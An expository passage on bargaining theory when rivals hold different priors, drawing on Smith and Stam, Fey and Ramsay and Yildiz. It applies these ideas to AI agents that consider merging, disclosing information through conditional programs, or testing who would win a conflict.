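Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, dropped the common prior. They modelled war as a random walk, a series of chance steps towards victory for one side or the other, during which the two sides can bargain. The sides have different priors about who would win if the war continued to the end, as Smith and Stam explained in a later reply, *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006). In the model, later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. This fits the idea that battles provide evidence, so a long war brings the two sides' estimates closer together.

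In a comment, *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) objected that this explains too little. They thought that saying nations fight because their priors differ is much like saying that nations fight because they like to. They asked what priors represent if they don't come from education, culture or experience.

They also argued that a common prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam had supposed. In one of their examples, put in terms of Ann and Bob, there are six equally likely states, and Ann's country wins in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. Ann can't tell it from 5 or 6, and Bob can't tell it from 3 or 5, so both give her a 1/3 chance of winning. Then both learn that the state is not 3. Ann stays at 1/3 but Bob moves to 1/2, so they now disagree, even though both are rational, share a prior and heard the same news.

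This is a good answer to the claim that shared news must make such countries agree. But if Ann and Bob pooled what they know, only states 2 and 5 would remain and both would say 1/2, so the example doesn't help explain a fight between transparent rivals. Fey and Ramsay accept that with a common prior, rational countries won't fight a costly war when it is common knowledge that a better alternative exists. They also say there is nothing inherently wrong with assuming different priors.

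Their complaint about explanation is fair for states, whose leaders really do have different educations and secrets. It is weaker for two programs that each put their own chance of winning at 0.7 only because of their random seeds. Hanson's question is whether the programs *ought* to keep those estimates, but if they do, the estimates rule out a deal.

### Optimism that does not delay a deal

Optimism about one's bargaining power is less of an obstacle to agreement than optimism about winning a fight. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz (2003) studied two people dividing a dollar that loses value until they agree. Each day, one of them is picked at random to propose a division, and each is sure of being picked on every remaining day.

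Suppose two rivals are splitting a dollar that loses 30 percent of its value overnight and is worthless after the second day. Whoever proposes on the second day can take everything, because the other has nothing to gain by refusing. Each rival is sure of being that proposer, so each expects to get 70 cents by waiting. They don't agree on the first day, because they would need $1.40 to satisfy them both and have only a dollar.

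With four days, they agree at once. If they reach the third day, they will wait for the fourth, for the reason just given. So on the second day, both know that a refusal means waiting two days, when each expects to take the whole dollar, by then worth 0.49 of its second-day value. The second day's proposer must therefore offer the other player 0.49 and can keep only 0.51. On the first day, each expects to be that proposer, but 0.51 of the next day's dollar is worth only about 0.36 today, so one dollar is more than enough to satisfy both.

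Each person's optimism limits what the other can hope to gain by waiting. Yildiz proved that this leads to immediate agreement if the optimism lasts long enough, both know each other's beliefs, and they don't expect events during the negotiation to change those beliefs much. If they expect larger changes, they may wait. Yildiz later showed that optimists can delay a deal in this way without private information to convey.

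The optimism must also be about shares in a future agreement. Suppose instead that each is sure it could walk away tomorrow with 0.6, while the other would get nothing by walking away. If a day's delay reduces the value by a tenth, each demands 0.54 today, so they can't agree, however many days remain. Ann and Bob are in this position because either can start a fight without the other's consent.

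In work on bargaining over risky assets, Yıldız found that even optimistic parties can always agree immediately if they can arrange every Pareto-optimal division. For Ann and Bob, one such division would give the mine to whoever would have won, but they have no way to carry it out.

### Two AIs that consider merging

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described an AI that wants to turn at least 60 percent of the accessible universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn at least 60 percent into staples. They can't both succeed, but a destructive war could make both fail. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the other goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

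The two AIs could toss a coin and build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery doesn't help if the AIs are too optimistic about a war. If each expects a war to give it a 0.6 chance of reaching its goal, after allowing for the damage, each will demand at least a 0.6 chance in the lottery.

In Dai's second example, two AIs with different priors find a safe, and trying a combination costs a dollar. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own combination and expects 2.7. In Dai's first proposal for mergers, *trade or merge?*, the merged AI would average the two AIs' priors as well as their utilities. It would give each combination a probability of 0.45. Since 0.45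 × 3 is 1.35, which is less than 2, it would keep the money, so the AIs would refuse to merge.

In the safe example, the trouble comes from averaging. A successor could instead try both guesses and give the contents to the AI whose guess opened the safe. Each AI would still expect 2.7, so their different priors would no longer be a reason to refuse. The paperclip and staple AIs have no such way to find out who would have won their war.

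### Disclosure between programs

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies Fearon's problem for AI agents. In its example, one country doesn't know whether another's army is strong, or which of two places is its weak point. An inspection would reveal both, and the first country could then attack the weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up at war with an opponent that thinks it is weak.

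Their solution is a program that reveals its information only to programs that will reveal theirs and follow an agreed plan. It punishes any program that won't. The agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code. If a copy tried to send out information the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

Earlier programs of this sort cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this approach as brittle. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program instead simulates what the other program would do. It occasionally cooperates without completing all its checks, so that the programs don't simulate each other forever.

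DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such agents can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided each expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it. But in their model, everyone's private information comes from a common prior. Ann and Bob have no private information. The programs could enforce a deal that both accepted, but each expects 0.6 from fighting, so no division of the mine can satisfy them both.

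The ability to disclose can even do harm without the ability to commit. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI that knows how strong a defender is and wants to help it. When the defender is strong, the AI will prove this to deter an attack, so an attacker can take silence as a sign of weakness. The defender can end up worse off on average than with no AI. It would avoid this if the AI could commit to silence before learning the defender's strength.

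In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome to the one that results. Ann and Bob's fight is costly in this sense. If Ann wins, both would have been better off if Bob had given her the mine. But before the fight, Bob thought Ann was less likely to win than he was.

### Testing who would win

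Suppose Ann and Bob disagree only about whether a shield that Ann has built works. Both think she would win with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Ann is 75 percent sure that it works and Bob is 75 percent sure that it doesn't, so each expects to win with probability 0.7.

They could test the shield against one of Bob's missiles before deciding what to do. If it works, both will put Ann's chance at 0.9, and they can give her 0.9 of the mine and Bob 0.1. If it fails, they can do the reverse. Before the test, each expects

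0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

from this plan, compared with 0.6 from fighting. Both would therefore accept the test if it cost each of them less than 0.1. The loser would also have no reason to break the deal. If the shield works, Bob expects nothing from a fight, after costs, and the deal gives him 0.1.

This plan works only if they agree about what the test shows. Suppose Bob thinks that a test on a firing range doesn't predict how the shield will do in a real battle. Even if the shield works on the range, he will still give himself a 0.7 chance of winning and demand 0.6, while Ann will now demand 0.8. They could instead fix the terms before the test. If Bob is 75 percent sure that the shield will fail on the range, he again expects 0.7 from the agreement and will sign. But if the shield works, he will get 0.1 when he expects 0.6 from a fight, so something has to hold him to the agreement.

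If the rivals can bind themselves like this, the test doesn't have to be about the fight. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and Bob thinks it is 0.3. They could agree that she gets the mine if it rains and he gets it if it stays dry, and each would expect a 0.7 chance of getting it. A fair coin wouldn't work, because each would expect only a 0.5 chance. A disagreement about something else can therefore make up for their disagreement about the fight, as long as they will be able to observe the answer.

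Ann and Bob could also fight a small contest with 1 percent of their forces, at a cost of 0.001 each, and give the whole mine to the winner. If each still thinks the chance of winning is 0.7, each expects a payoff of 0.699. This works only if the costs shrink with the size of the fight and the loser again accepts the result. A rival whose main advantage is its large reserves would probably refuse.

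Simulating the fight would use even fewer resources, but someone has to enter the probability that the shield will work, and the rivals disagree about that probability. A simulation can expose a mistake in calculation, but it adds no new observation of the shield. The rivals could still agree to be bound by its result, as they might with a lottery. They would have to commit before either ran the program, because a rival that learned it was going to lose would refuse.

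If Ann and Bob are AIs, they can also hold the loser to the result by merging into a single successor before the test. The successor would take over the mine and their weapons, test the shield, and then serve their interests in the agreed proportions. Each would first have to check that the successor would run the test fairly and act on the result. Dai thought it would be much easier for two AIs to verify a successor while building it than to prove what code an existing AI was running.
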